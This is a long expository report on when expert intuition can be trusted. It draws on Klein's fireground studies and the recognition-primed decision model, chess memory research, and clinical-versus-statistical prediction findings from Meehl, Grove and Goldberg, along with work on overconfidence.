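# When expert intuition can be trusted and when experts miss a changed environment

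## What intuition and a changed environment are

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind at once, without awareness of the cues that prompted it. People with long experience rely on these judgments in fields such as medicine, firefighting, chess and finance, and psychologists have studied their successes and failures since the mid-twentieth century. Some failures occur because the person never had the skill, and others because conditions have changed since a skilled person learned it.

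Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, describe a fire captain who led his crew into a house that showed smoke but no flames. Within three minutes they found flames shooting up now and then in a room beyond the living room and turned the hose on them, with little effect. The room stayed unusually hot and quiet, and the captain noticed both because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered his men out. Moments later the floor collapsed, and the captain escaped through a window. The real fire was in the basement, where he had never suspected one.

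The captain attributed his order to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues attribute it to his experience. An officer who has attended many ordinary house fires expects heat, noise and the effect of water to go together. In this fire they did not, and on the researchers' reading that mismatch was the cue, the observable feature of the situation that prompted the judgment. Nothing in the captain's account suggests that he weighed leaving against staying. Most of the officers in the study also acted without comparing options. The researchers used the officers' interviews to develop their recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one action, tests it in imagination and acts. The captain's case is unusual because his failure to recognise the fire as typical prompted the order.

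The captain also told this story ten years after the event. He could name the heat and the quiet as the things that had felt wrong, so the cues were not wholly hidden from him, at least by the time of the interview. But by then he also knew about the basement, and that may have tidied his memory of what he had noticed and when.

### Intuition as recognition

The standard account of how intuitive judgments arise comes from Herbert Simon, a psychologist who built computer models of human thinking. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he imagines a gifted cook who is asked how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. Simon thinks her remark sums up the research on experts rather well. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information contains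 the answer. Intuition, in his words, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

Simon meant this literally enough to program it. He described an expert's knowledge as a large set of "productions", rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", which together work like an indexed encyclopedia. When a doctor notices certain symptoms, a diagnosis comes to mind, or the thought that a further test is needed. The diagnosis then cues the prognosis and the usual treatments. A condition can include the person's current goal as well as what they see, so the same sight can prompt different actions in different contexts.

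The account explains intuition without appealing to magic. It also shows why intuition can fail when conditions change. The expert matches the "if" half of each rule to the present situation but learned the "then" half in the past, and no step in between tests whether the stored information still holds. As long as the cue looks the same, the old answer will come as quickly as ever.

Simon's sentence is probably too broad, because it covers all intuition. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), endorse it as a definition of *skilled* intuition. Kahneman had studied the errors of intuitive judgment in experiments and Klein had studied experienced professionals in the field, but both accepted that people have many intuitions that aren't based on relevant experience. These intuitions also come from memory. A person faced with a hard question may answer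 an easier one without noticing the substitution, and the result can feel just like recognition.

Kahneman and Klein describe what the two sorts of intuition have in common using a distinction already popular in psychology. System 1 operations are automatic, involuntary and almost effortless, such as hearing tiredness in a familiar voice on the telephone. System 2 operations are controlled and take effort and attention, such as multiplying 17 by 24, filling in a tax form or parking in a narrow space. Intuitive judgments come from System 1. Checking them is a System 2 operation, as is monitoring one's own thinking in general. This monitoring suffers when other demanding tasks compete for attention, as several do for a commander at a fire.

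Skilled work usually draws on both System 1 and System 2. An officer who pictures how a rescue would go before ordering it is using System 2 to check an idea from System 1. Simon gives a similar example from chess, where a master looks ahead through many possible continuations in a tournament but relies almost entirely on recognition when playing several weaker opponents at once. The fast play is weaker, though Simon judges the difference to be small and gives no figures.

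People cannot trace the source of an intuition because intuition is a form of recognition, and they are not aware of how they recognise things. Someone who meets a friend in the street immediately recognises her and can recall what he knows about her, but he is not aware of the process and could not list her features well enough for a stranger to pick her out. The same is true of professionals. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers identified the cues only by taking the nurses back through particular cases in detail.

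Nurses cannot readily say what a sound judgment is based on, and people who make unsound judgments cannot either. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot tell a correct intuition from a faulty one by how it feels. Confidence is not a reliable guide, because it depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, and weak information can be very consistent.

### How people learn a skill, and who counts as an expert

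A cue is what a person observes, the outcome is what happens afterwards, and feedback is whatever the person learns about the outcome. Another incident from the fire study includes all three. An officer at a burning plastics factory had aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water was reaching the heart of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It did not, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. An officer who has watched smoke change colour, or fail to, at dozens of fires has received prompt feedback many times, which is how a cue becomes useful.

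Many occupations do not give prompt and complete feedback. Someone who interviews job applicants sees how the successful ones turn out, perhaps a year later, and never sees how the rejected ones would have done. Kahneman and Klein therefore look first at the environment when they judge an intuition. They call an environment "high-validity" when there are stable relations between cues that people could identify, at least in principle, and later events or the outcomes of actions. A change in the environment matters when it alters these relations. A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good players find favourable bets more often than bad ones but still lose hands.

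One of the two main ways to decide who is an expert is to measure performance. Chess is the clearest case, because a player's rating depends on wins and losses against other rated players, not on reputation. In other fields, researchers sometimes set a harder test by comparing a professional's predictions with those of a statistical formula that uses the same information. A clinician can predict better than every novice but worse than the formula, so whether she counts as an expert depends partly on which comparison is used.

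Most occupations have no such scores, so researchers generally rely on the judgment of peers. Firefighters, for example, say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain colleague had been in charge. Kahneman and Klein accept this kind of evidence if the colleagues agree and their agreement reflects real features of successful performance. Unlike years of service, peer judgment can distinguish a very good commander from a mediocre one who joined at the same time. But it is weaker evidence than a rating, because colleagues may admire decisiveness or luck rather than skill.

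A rating or a reputation is evidence that someone did well under the conditions at the time they earned it. A chess rating falls when its holder begins to lose, but a reputation can long outlast the skill behind it, particularly where outcomes are slow to appear. The expert's own belief in their skill may last just as long.

### Kinds of change

In this report, an environment has changed when the cases, the rules or the relations between cues and outcomes differ from those under which a person learned the skill. The distinction between these changes matters because they make different parts of the skill unusable, and some are much easier to notice than others.

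**Unfamiliar cases.** A cook who has roasted chickens for twenty years buys a goose. Her oven and the way heat cooks meat haven't changed, but she has no experience with this bird. The fire study contains an extreme example. In midwinter, a tank ruptured at a pumping station for oil and natural gas, and the oil caught fire, sending up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Fire companies from six small towns arrived to find no water on the site and very little foam. Klein and colleagues describe the chiefs as back at the level of novices because they had no typical case to match this one to. The chiefs struggled for two days to work out what to do, then set the third aside for planning. The fire took seven days to contain, and success came largely from consultants who had handled fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

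The chiefs knew that they were lost, but a new case can also look like an old one. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters at a burning skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports had been unexpectedly damaged. The crews had fought building fires for years without a chance to learn how such a structure behaves, yet much of what they saw would have been familiar.

**New rules.** Suppose friends who play cards every week agree that aces will now count low. The cards look the same, and a hand full of aces still gives a player a small lift before he remembers the new rule. Changes like this are usually announced, as when a legislature abolishes a tax deduction or a hospital withdraws a drug from its approved list. The person therefore knows about the change, unlike firefighters in most skyscraper fires. But knowing a new rule depends on System 2, while on Simon's account the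 old response is a stored rule triggered by recognition. The old response will probably keep coming to mind until practice replaces it, and the person will probably sometimes act on it when tired or busy.

**Old cues that now predict something else.** A shopper has bought one make of kettle all her life because it lasts. The company sells the name to another manufacturer, who puts the same badge on cheaper kettles. She still recognises the badge, but it is no longer a sign that the kettle will last. Similarly, with the newborns in intensive care, a few of the signs by which the nurses recognised infection were the opposite of the signs in adults. A nurse arriving from an adult ward would read those signs the wrong way round, and she would have no reason to feel unsure because they would look familiar. Her patients have changed rather than medicine, but the effect on her judgment is the same.

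This last kind of change seems the most dangerous. The cook with the goose can remember little that helps, which is itself a warning. The shopper and the nurse do remember an answer, so they can learn only from outcomes that it no longer works. They learn this late, and where feedback is poor they may never learn it.

People often confuse these changes with a fourth situation, in which the environment hasn't changed but a familiar answer keeps people from noticing a better one. Psychologists call this the set effect, or Einstellung effect. For example, a man drives to work by the same road for ten years and never discovers a shorter one that was there all along. A rescue in the fire study is somewhat similar. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious, on the metal supports of a sign. The commander rejected the standard harness because it fastens from the front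 and she was lying face down. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, couldn't think of a way to adapt it, and settled on the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. All this took less than a minute. The belt was made for sturdy people in thick coats, and she slipped out of it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her.

Afterwards the commander realised that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Ropes had gone out of favour as rescue tools, and the idea had never occurred to him. He thought of it only in hindsight and nobody tested it, so the case illustrates the effect without proving it. He was not simply rigid, since he had rejected two standard options within seconds. But the rope was not among the options that came to mind, and up-to-date knowledge of the world would not have changed that. For the same reason, an experiment in which a familiar method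 keeps experts from seeing a shorter one is evidence of fixation, but does not by itself show that they would miss a change in their surroundings.

Few researchers now dispute that expert intuition exists. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making is real but emerges only under specifiable conditions. That leaves open when a fluent judgment deserves trust, and whether the person making it can tell if the conditions that once earned that trust have gone. The captain could tell because the room stayed hot when it should have cooled, but the shopper has no such sign until her kettle breaks.

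## The case for trusting experienced recognition

Much of the early evidence that an expert's first idea deserves trust comes from chess, where players have ratings and strong players can judge each other's moves. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who began studying grandmasters in the 1930s, found surprisingly few differences between how masters and weaker players think about a position. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and did not look noticeably further ahead. But masters thought of good moves early, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

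De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares. Scores dropped sharply below master level.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. After one five-second look at a middle-game position with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the other two, and all three did worse than the beginner had with real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from seeing familiar arrangements in real positions, which random boards lack, rather than simply from having a better memory.

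Chase and Simon called these arrangements "chunks". A person can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but if each item is a familiar group of four or five pieces, five of them cover most of a board. When the players rebuilt a position, they put pieces down in quick bursts, and the researchers treated a pause of two seconds or more as the border between chunks. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later replication, supports the two-second rule, although its masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. The usual order-of-magnitude estimate is that a master has stored 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. In Simon's account of intuition, each pattern can also bring a plausible move to mind.

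Three players is a small sample, and later work has weakened the most striking result. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that experts do remember random material from their own field better than other people do. Still, the master's memory clearly depended on what he had seen before. He complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that he could not get the sense of a board in the middle of an exchange of pieces. He scored 62 percent on those boards, and 81 percent when Chase and Simon gave him new positions from master games with no exchange under way.

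A chess player can remember a position without choosing a good move in it, and usually has a few minutes to choose. The main evidence about how experienced people choose without that time comes from firefighters.

### The fireground study

In 1985 Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fire officers about emergencies that had tested them. The officers each had at least 12 years' experience, and the average was 23. In interviews of about two hours, each officer first told the whole story without interruption, and the interviewer then went back through it to establish the order of events. At each point where the officer could have done something else, the interviewer asked what he had noticed, what he was trying to achieve and which other actions he had considered. The interviews produced 32 accounts with 156 "decision points". The officers estimated that 132 of the 156 decisions took less than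 a minute.

The researchers had expected officers under such pressure to compare only two options, since they had no time for a long list. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but the officers usually compared none. At 127 of the decision points, just over 80 percent, the officer recognised the situation as typical and responded in the usual way. At another 11, he faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. He compared options at only 18, or under 12 percent. Eight of those 18 came from one event, the week-long fire at the oil pumping station, where the chiefs had no typical case to go by.

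Even the officers who compared options rarely did so at length. Most decided based on one consideration, such as safety or speed. For example, an officer checking houses near a gas leak considered whether to break into an empty one or look for a key. Concern for his service's reputation settled the matter, and he left the door alone so that nobody could call firefighters "ax-wielding morons".

The researchers also expected the officers to reason from particular fires they remembered, but found only three examples. In one, an officer saw a billboard above a burning roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen into the street, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise the officers spoke of typical house and apartment fires. They had attended so many that the individual fires had merged in memory, much as most people know what a supermarket is like without recalling any one visit.

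### The recognition-primed decision model

In the recognition-primed decision model, a person who recognises a situation knows from memory which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and which action is typical, as Klein describes in his chapter of Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), *Decision Making in Action*. If what they expect doesn't happen, they can tell that they have misread the situation, as the officer at the plastics factory did when the smoke failed to turn white.

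*Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes three forms a decision can take. In the simplest, the person recognises the situation and carries out the typical action. This is probably the most common form, and from outside it hardly looks like a decision. One captain at a house fire sent a crew in through the front door with a hose, and said he had considered nothing else. When interviewers asked about going round the back and spraying through the windows, he agreed that this might have been quicker, but it would have driven the fire further into the house. He added that officers who should know better did this too often, to reduce the risk to their crews. He had good reasons for his order, although he had not gone through them when he gave it.

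The second form begins when the person is unsure what is happening, either from the start or because an expectation has failed. He tries to build a story that accounts for what he has seen. If there are two possible explanations, he may build a story for each and ask which is more plausible. Once he has settled on an explanation, he again recognises a typical situation and the typical action that goes with it.

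Klein illustrates diagnosis with an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about an unidentified Libyan airliner in 1973. The general was willing to believe that it was a commercial flight that had strayed off course, until it appeared to prepare for landing and then turned away to the west. He could not think of a reason an honest pilot would do that, so he concluded that the flight was not legitimate and ordered his forces to bring it down. It was a lost passenger plane, and most of the people on board died. Klein comments that even in hindsight it is hard to specify a better strategy. That seems too generous, because the general treated his failure to imagine an innocent explanation as evidence that there wasn't one, and people can fail to imagine things that are true. The example shows how diagnosis works but gives little reason to trust it.

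In the third form, the person understands the situation but isn't sure the typical action will work, so he first imagines carrying it out, which Klein calls mental simulation. If he sees no problem, he acts. Otherwise he tries to fix the plan, and if he can't, he moves on to the next most typical action. The commander at the overpass rescue rejected the standard harness this way, after picturing the danger of turning the woman over.

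Another officer used mental simulation to justify departing from routine. He reached a crashed car whose doors had jammed, with the driver unconscious inside, and other firefighters shouted at him to fetch the hydraulic tool for prying metal apart. He noticed that the crash had almost severed the roof from its posts. He had heard of lifting a victim out through the top of a car but had never done it. He imagined the lift twice, including the angle and where to put the backboard, and it seemed to work both times. His crew cut away the roof. The officer had apparently not foreseen that the driver's legs would be wedged under the dashboard, and other firefighters had to free them before the crew could lift him out safely.

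In all three forms, the person considers one action at a time and takes the first that seems good enough. Simon had called this "satisficing", in contrast to searching for the best option. He did not explain how people could find a workable option without first generating many. In the model, experience brings one to mind. The model also explains why officers could act at any moment during the process. They always had a plan ready, while someone scoring five plans against each other has none until the scoring is done.

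### A fire in a laundry chute

One incident in the appendix to the fire study illustrates most of the model. On an evening in December 1981, a caller reported a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. The captain arrived about five minutes later and saw no smoke or flames from the front. He knew this type of building. He and his driver walked through the snow to a side stairwell and went down to the basement, where he saw at once that the clothes chute was on fire. The chute, a thin metal duct with a wooden casing, ran to the top floor.

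The captain had recognised a fire that was climbing a vertical shaft and, he thought, had only just started. His goal was to put it out, and the important cue was how far it had climbed. He expected his crews to get above it in time because the call was recent and the front of the building had looked clear. Crews typically attack such a fire from above, so he ordered a hose into the building, intending it for the second floor, and did not consider evacuating anyone.

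His expectation then failed repeatedly. He had not said which floor he meant, and the lieutenant took the first hose to the first floor, where the fire had already passed. The captain sent a second hose to the second floor, and about a minute later the crew reported that the fire had passed there too. He sent a third hose to the third floor, with the same result. When he returned to the front of the building, he saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing.

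He now pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute, hit the top and spread along the corridor to the front. He diagnosed the fire by constructing this story, which took him almost no time. The new story changed his goal to getting people out, and the front staircase, which had hardly mattered before, became the escape route he had to protect. He no longer expected to contain the fire with the crews he had, so he sent one to search the top floor and called for more crews. Seven minutes had passed since his first report of a working fire. The crews brought out about twenty people, and the fire took about an hour to contain.

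In the 1993 book, Klein uses this incident to show how recognition guides a competent commander. In the appendix, Klein and colleagues judge the captain more harshly, writing that his first assessment was wrong because it was incomplete and that his attempts to correct it were "too little, too late". Both descriptions seem fair. The captain decided in the way the model describes both when he was mistaken and when he was right, so evidence that experts decide by recognition does not by itself show that they decide well. He dropped his first plan completely when he noticed that his assessment was wrong, but by then he had sent three hoses up the building, one floor at a time.

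### Whether the officers' accounts can be trusted

This evidence all comes from people describing their own thoughts afterwards. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued, from laboratory experiments, that people often have little awareness of what influenced their behaviour. If so, officers might sincerely but wrongly report that they did not compare options.

Klein and colleagues answer that they asked each officer to go back to a particular moment and say what he had seen, heard and thought. They never simply asked why he did something, which invites people to make up a theory. They looked first for rules and comparisons, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. When the researchers suggested options the officers might have weighed, the officers insisted that they had not thought of them at the time.

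This is a good answer to the suspicion that the interviewers led the officers to the answer they wanted, but a weaker one to the worry about memory. Eleven of the 32 incidents were more than three years old, and an officer could easily forget a passing doubt about an order that worked. It also cannot rule out a comparison made outside awareness. Klein replies in the 1993 book that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so the burden of proof lies with those who believe in the hidden comparison. He adds that a systematic analysis is unlikely to fit into less than a minute. That makes recognition the more plausible account of the fast decisions, though it does not show that the officers had full access to their own thinking. In the original study, Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

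A more awkward problem with the 156 decision points is that the officers seldom felt they were choosing anything, so the researchers had to decide where the choices lay. They called this part of the analysis "largely inferential". When an officer could name no alternative, the researchers asked what a novice might mistakenly try, and sometimes supplied an alternative themselves. They counted a decision whenever they could find two options.

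Klein defends this because someone with less experience might have taken the other course. That is a reasonable definition, but it makes the reported share of decisions made by recognition depend on how many easy decisions the researchers chose to count. Sending a hose towards a fire instead of away from it shows little expertise, and counting a hundred such decisions would push the share close to 100 percent. The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way, because each incident took three to seven hours to code.

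Later studies dealt with some of this. Klein's colleagues tested their coding and found that coders agreed between 87 and 94 percent of the time. They counted a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had compared two options, even if he soon gave up, which made the results less favorable to the model. In a second study of fire commanders, they left out routine decisions. The table shows the results Klein and colleagues collected in 1993.

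| Group | Decision points | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders, first study, routine decisions included | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced fire commanders, non-routine decisions only | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, non-routine decisions only | 33 | 46% |
| Commanders at forest fires | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

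Without the easy decisions, the share made by recognition falls from 80 percent to 58, which is still most of the decisions the researchers picked for their difficulty. The design engineers relied on recognition even though they were under no time pressure. At the forest fires, commanders used recognition for 56 percent of decisions about fighting the fire but only 39 percent of decisions about the organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

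The 12-point gap between experienced and novice fire commanders is in the direction Klein expected, but with 48 decisions in one group and 33 in the other, it could easily be due to chance. The table is better evidence that recognition is common than that it grows with experience.

Klein later gave a range of 50 to 95 percent for experienced people across several occupations. In one study he cites, of real air-defence incidents on US Navy Aegis cruisers, commanding officers and tactical action officers compared options less than 5 percent of the time. Klein reports that airline crews in a simulator and British Army officers in exercises, studied by other teams, also rarely compared options.

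### Whether the first idea is a good one

None of these percentages measures success. Klein and colleagues say they were studying how officers decided, not whether the decisions were correct, and that they found errors of judgment in some cases. In one case in the appendix, a chief misread the spread of a fire, and his men ended up climbing out of second-floor windows.

Researchers in naturalistic decision making, the tradition Klein works in, study how experienced people make decisions in the field, usually on tasks with no agreed right answer. In his later work, Klein therefore treats experts' own strategies as the standard for judging novices. This may be useful for training, but it can't show that the experts are good, because they meet that standard by definition. Where outcomes can be scored, simple statistical rules have often outperformed experienced professionals.

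The case for trusting recognition therefore needs evidence with an outside measure, which chess can provide. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short summary on his website, the model's most critical claim is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. In 1995 Klein and three colleagues tested this with 16 skilled players. They showed each player four difficult positions, asked him to think aloud, and wrote down the first move he mentioned, whether or not he ultimately chose it. Panels of grandmasters had already analysed the games these positions came from and awarded points to the moves they considered playable.

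The grandmasters had given points to 20 of the 124 legal moves in the four positions, so a player who picked at random would have chosen one of these about one time in six. Of the 64 first moves in the experiment, 41 had earned points, or almost two in three. The players had not yet examined these moves, so this is fairly direct evidence that useful options come to a skilled person's mind before any analysis.

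This result is less impressive than it looks, however. The comparison with random moves sets a low bar, because even a weak club player does not pick moves at random. And the grandmasters would not have played 23 of the 64 first moves, more than a third. A good player who always trusted his first idea in these difficult positions would often have gone wrong.

*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) reports a related experiment with three groups of chess players of different strength. The players saw tactical positions, where the next few moves are decisive, and strategic ones, where the consequences come later. They chose a move quickly, then gave other candidate moves, then picked the one they thought best. The weaker players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. Raab then repeated the experiment with slightly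 weaker players who were still experts. This time the first move that came to mind was not clearly better than the ones that followed. If that result holds up, players' first ideas become clearly better than their later ones only quite late in their development, and many people who reasonably count as experts may not have reached that point.

Two laboratory experiments outside chess also support trusting experienced intuition. *When should I trust my gut* (2012) compares intuition with analysis in judgments about basketball and about whether designer handbags were genuine. Neither task breaks down easily into parts that a person can assess one by one. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well than among people who did not. Whether to trust one's first idea therefore depends on who has the idea and on what subject.

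In their ordinary work, the neonatal nurses suspected infections that blood tests later confirmed. That is a much better check on intuition than a fire officer's belief that he gave the right order. Knowing how often the nurses suspected an infection in a healthy baby would make the check better still, because a nurse who worried about every baby would also catch every infection early.

Even a good first idea may be worse than one reached by thinking longer. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave expert chess players complex tactical problems and varied how long the players could think before choosing a move. The results suggest that "you're better off thinking", according to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012). So skilled players do not get the full benefit of their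 skill from recognition alone.

Moxley's result is consistent with the recognition-primed model, which includes a stage at which the person tests the first idea before acting on it. But it counts against using the model as a reason to skip that stage. Klein says that comparing options makes sense when people have ample time, need the best answer rather than a workable one, must justify their choice to others, or face a problem that requires a lot of computation. A tactical chess position has at least two of these features. He recommends that experienced people rely on recognition when time is short, conditions keep changing and the goals are unclear.

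The value of extra thinking also depends on what happens while the expert thinks. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Zakay and Wooler in which training in systematic comparison helped people when they had enough time, but showed no sign of helping when they had to decide quickly. A chess position doesn't change while the player thinks, but the fire in the clothes chute climbed three floors in about three minutes, and by then the captain could no longer use even the best plan for the second floor.

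## The case for doubting confident experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of a simple statistical rule. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, and they forecast such things as how well students would do academically and whether patients would reoffend or become violent. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the rules were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

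A rule of this kind can be simple. To predict college grades, for example, a researcher might multiply each applicant's school grades and test score by fixed weights and add the results. The researcher derives the weights from the records of earlier students whose college grades are already known. An interviewer knows much more about the applicant, but in Meehl's review the extra knowledge did not improve the forecasts.

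Meehl blamed this partly on clinicians neglecting base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in the whole group. Suppose 5 of every 100 patients on a ward become violent, and a certain angry manner shows up in 4 of those 5 but also in 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of the 23 patients with that manner will become violent, so a clinician who predicts violence from the manner alone will usually be wrong. Meehl later wrote that he was reluctant to attend case conferences, where clinicians discuss individual patients, because this kind of reasoning annoyed him.

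Kahneman read Meehl's review in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that field tests, other observations and a personal interview let him get to know each candidate and predict how the man would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer training school then showed that the assessments barely predicted who would do well. Kahneman was still just as sure of the next candidate as before, and he later named this unjustified confidence the "illusion of validity".

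Kahneman's story has the same weakness as the fire captain's, because he was describing his own state of mind decades later and nobody had measured his confidence at the time. But the story does not obviously flatter him. His confidence is also harder to explain away than most, because he knew from the figures that the assessments in general were almost worthless, and this knowledge had no effect on how any particular candidate struck him.

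### How often the formula wins

Meehl's 20 or so studies were a small and mixed collection. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. Statistical methods did better in 63 studies, clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. On average, the statistical methods were about 10 percent more accurate. Some of their largest advantages were in predicting suicide attempts, job turnover, juvenile delinquency and how long psychiatric patients would stay in hospital, and in detecting throat infections.

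These figures are less one-sided than people sometimes suggest. Clinicians did at least as well as the formula in just over half of the studies (73 of 136). Grove and colleagues also report that the formula had a substantial advantage in 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the analysis. They left out forecasts about anything other than people, such as the weather and horse races, two fields in which Larrick and Feiler report that experienced forecasters judge probabilities very well.

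Still, a tie is a poor result for clinicians, who need years of training and an hour with the patient to match a sum that takes a few seconds. They did better in only 8 of the 136 comparisons, though they generally believed that their judgment added something.

The two camps now mostly agree on this finding. Klein distrusts formal methods and enjoys hearing about their failures, yet in 2009 he and Kahneman jointly called the evidence compelling, at least under certain conditions. As an everyday example, they cite personal lending, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgment. They think the decisions have become faster, cheaper and fairer as a result.

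### A judge against a model of the same judge

A formula fitted to thousands of known outcomes has an advantage over a clinician who has not learned from them. Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, removed this advantage by fitting formulas only to the clinicians' own judgments.

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) used judgments that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The patients already had a clear diagnosis from their hospital or clinic, so the ratings could be checked against it. The test gave 11 numbers for each patient. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses. He then rated the patients again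 with the weighted sum, which he called the judge's model.

The models were generally more accurate than the people they imitated. The table shows how closely each set of ratings correlated with the true diagnosis, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighting of the 11 scores | .46 |
| Most accurate model of a judge | .43 |
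| Most accurate judge | .39 |
| Average rating of all 29 judges | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a judge | .31 |
| Typical judge | .28 |
| Least accurate model of a judge | .16 |
| Least accurate judge | .14 |

Goldberg explains why a model of a clinician's judgments can be more accurate than the clinician. A clinician "has his days". He gets tired or bored, or has just had an argument, so he may rate the same set of scores differently on Monday and on Thursday. These variations have nothing to do with the patient and can only make the ratings less accurate. The model avoids them by applying the clinician's usual weights every time.

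The model also leaves out anything clever that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that a high score on one scale means something different when another is low. Whether it wins depends on which loss is larger. Goldberg uses an equation for the judge's accuracy that separates the two:

accuracy of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here Re is how closely the best weighted sum of the scores follows the true diagnosis, and Rs is how closely the judge's own weighted sum follows the judge's ratings. G is the agreement between those two sums. C is the agreement between the part of the diagnosis that the first sum misses and the part of the ratings that the second misses, so it measures whether the judge's departures from his own weighted sum tend to be right.

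The model's accuracy is G × Re, so replacing the judge with the model gains G × Re × (1 − Rs) and loses the whole second term. With Goldberg's averages for all 861 patients, the gain is about .07 and the loss about .045, so the typical model is more accurate by a little under .03. C was slightly above zero, which means the judges' departures from the model contained some real insight, but that insight added less accuracy than the noise took away.

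When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, much of the noise cancelled out, and the model of this average was slightly worse than the average itself. In the equation, the gain shrinks to under .04 and the loss grows to just over .05. This supports his explanation well, because the model stopped helping once there was little noise left for it to remove.

Kahneman and Klein slightly overstate the case when they call noise the only plausible explanation of the result, because a model also removes departures that are consistent but mistaken. According to the lore about this test, psychotic and neurotic patients differed in the pattern of their scores, and Goldberg says that his psychologists believed it. A psychologist who consistently applied a worthless pattern would also have lost to his model. But there is separate evidence of inconsistency, because people who see the same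 case twice often reach different conclusions. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 review of many such studies also found that lack of consistency was crucial in explaining why models beat their judges.

The model's advantage held in five of the seven groups of patients, and also when Goldberg built the models from a small set of cases and tested them on new ones. But a rise from .28 to .31 is so small that clinicians would hardly notice it. The gap between the best psychologist (.39) and the worst (.14) was far larger, so a patient would have gained more from a better psychologist than from a model of the same psychologist.

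### Forecasts of political events

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, spent about fifteen years collecting long-range forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated and experienced specialists, and published the results in 2005. Kahneman and Klein write that the specialists' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler cite the same work for a milder claim, that political pundits are "only marginally better than novices".

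Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the specialists for failed long-range political forecasts. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody could say how, and no expert could have predicted the difference. They conclude that long-range political forecasting is impossible.

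The claim that long-term political forecasting has no useful cues goes further than Tetlock's results support. If specialists and newspaper readers do equally badly, neither group has found cues that work, but some weak ones may still exist. Either way, someone who hears a specialist on television predict a distant country's politics ten years ahead should give the forecast about as much weight as a well-read neighbour's. The specialist may still know a great deal about the country, which is partly why the forecast is so persuasive.

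### Why weak evidence can feel strong

Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 percent confident of a prediction, they are typically right only about 70 percent of the time. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. The participants got 53 percent right, barely better than chance. In a series of such experiments in 1977, people who were right about half the time estimated their chances of being right at 65 to 70 percent.

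Extra information can make overconfidence worse. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, which the same textbook reports, people read a case study and estimated how accurate their judgments about it were. The gap between their estimates and their actual accuracy grew as they read more. A longer story may inspire more confidence because it seems more coherent, even if it doesn't make judgments more accurate. Similarly, an employer who receives three warm references may feel much surer than with one, even if all three referees are repeating the same anecdote.

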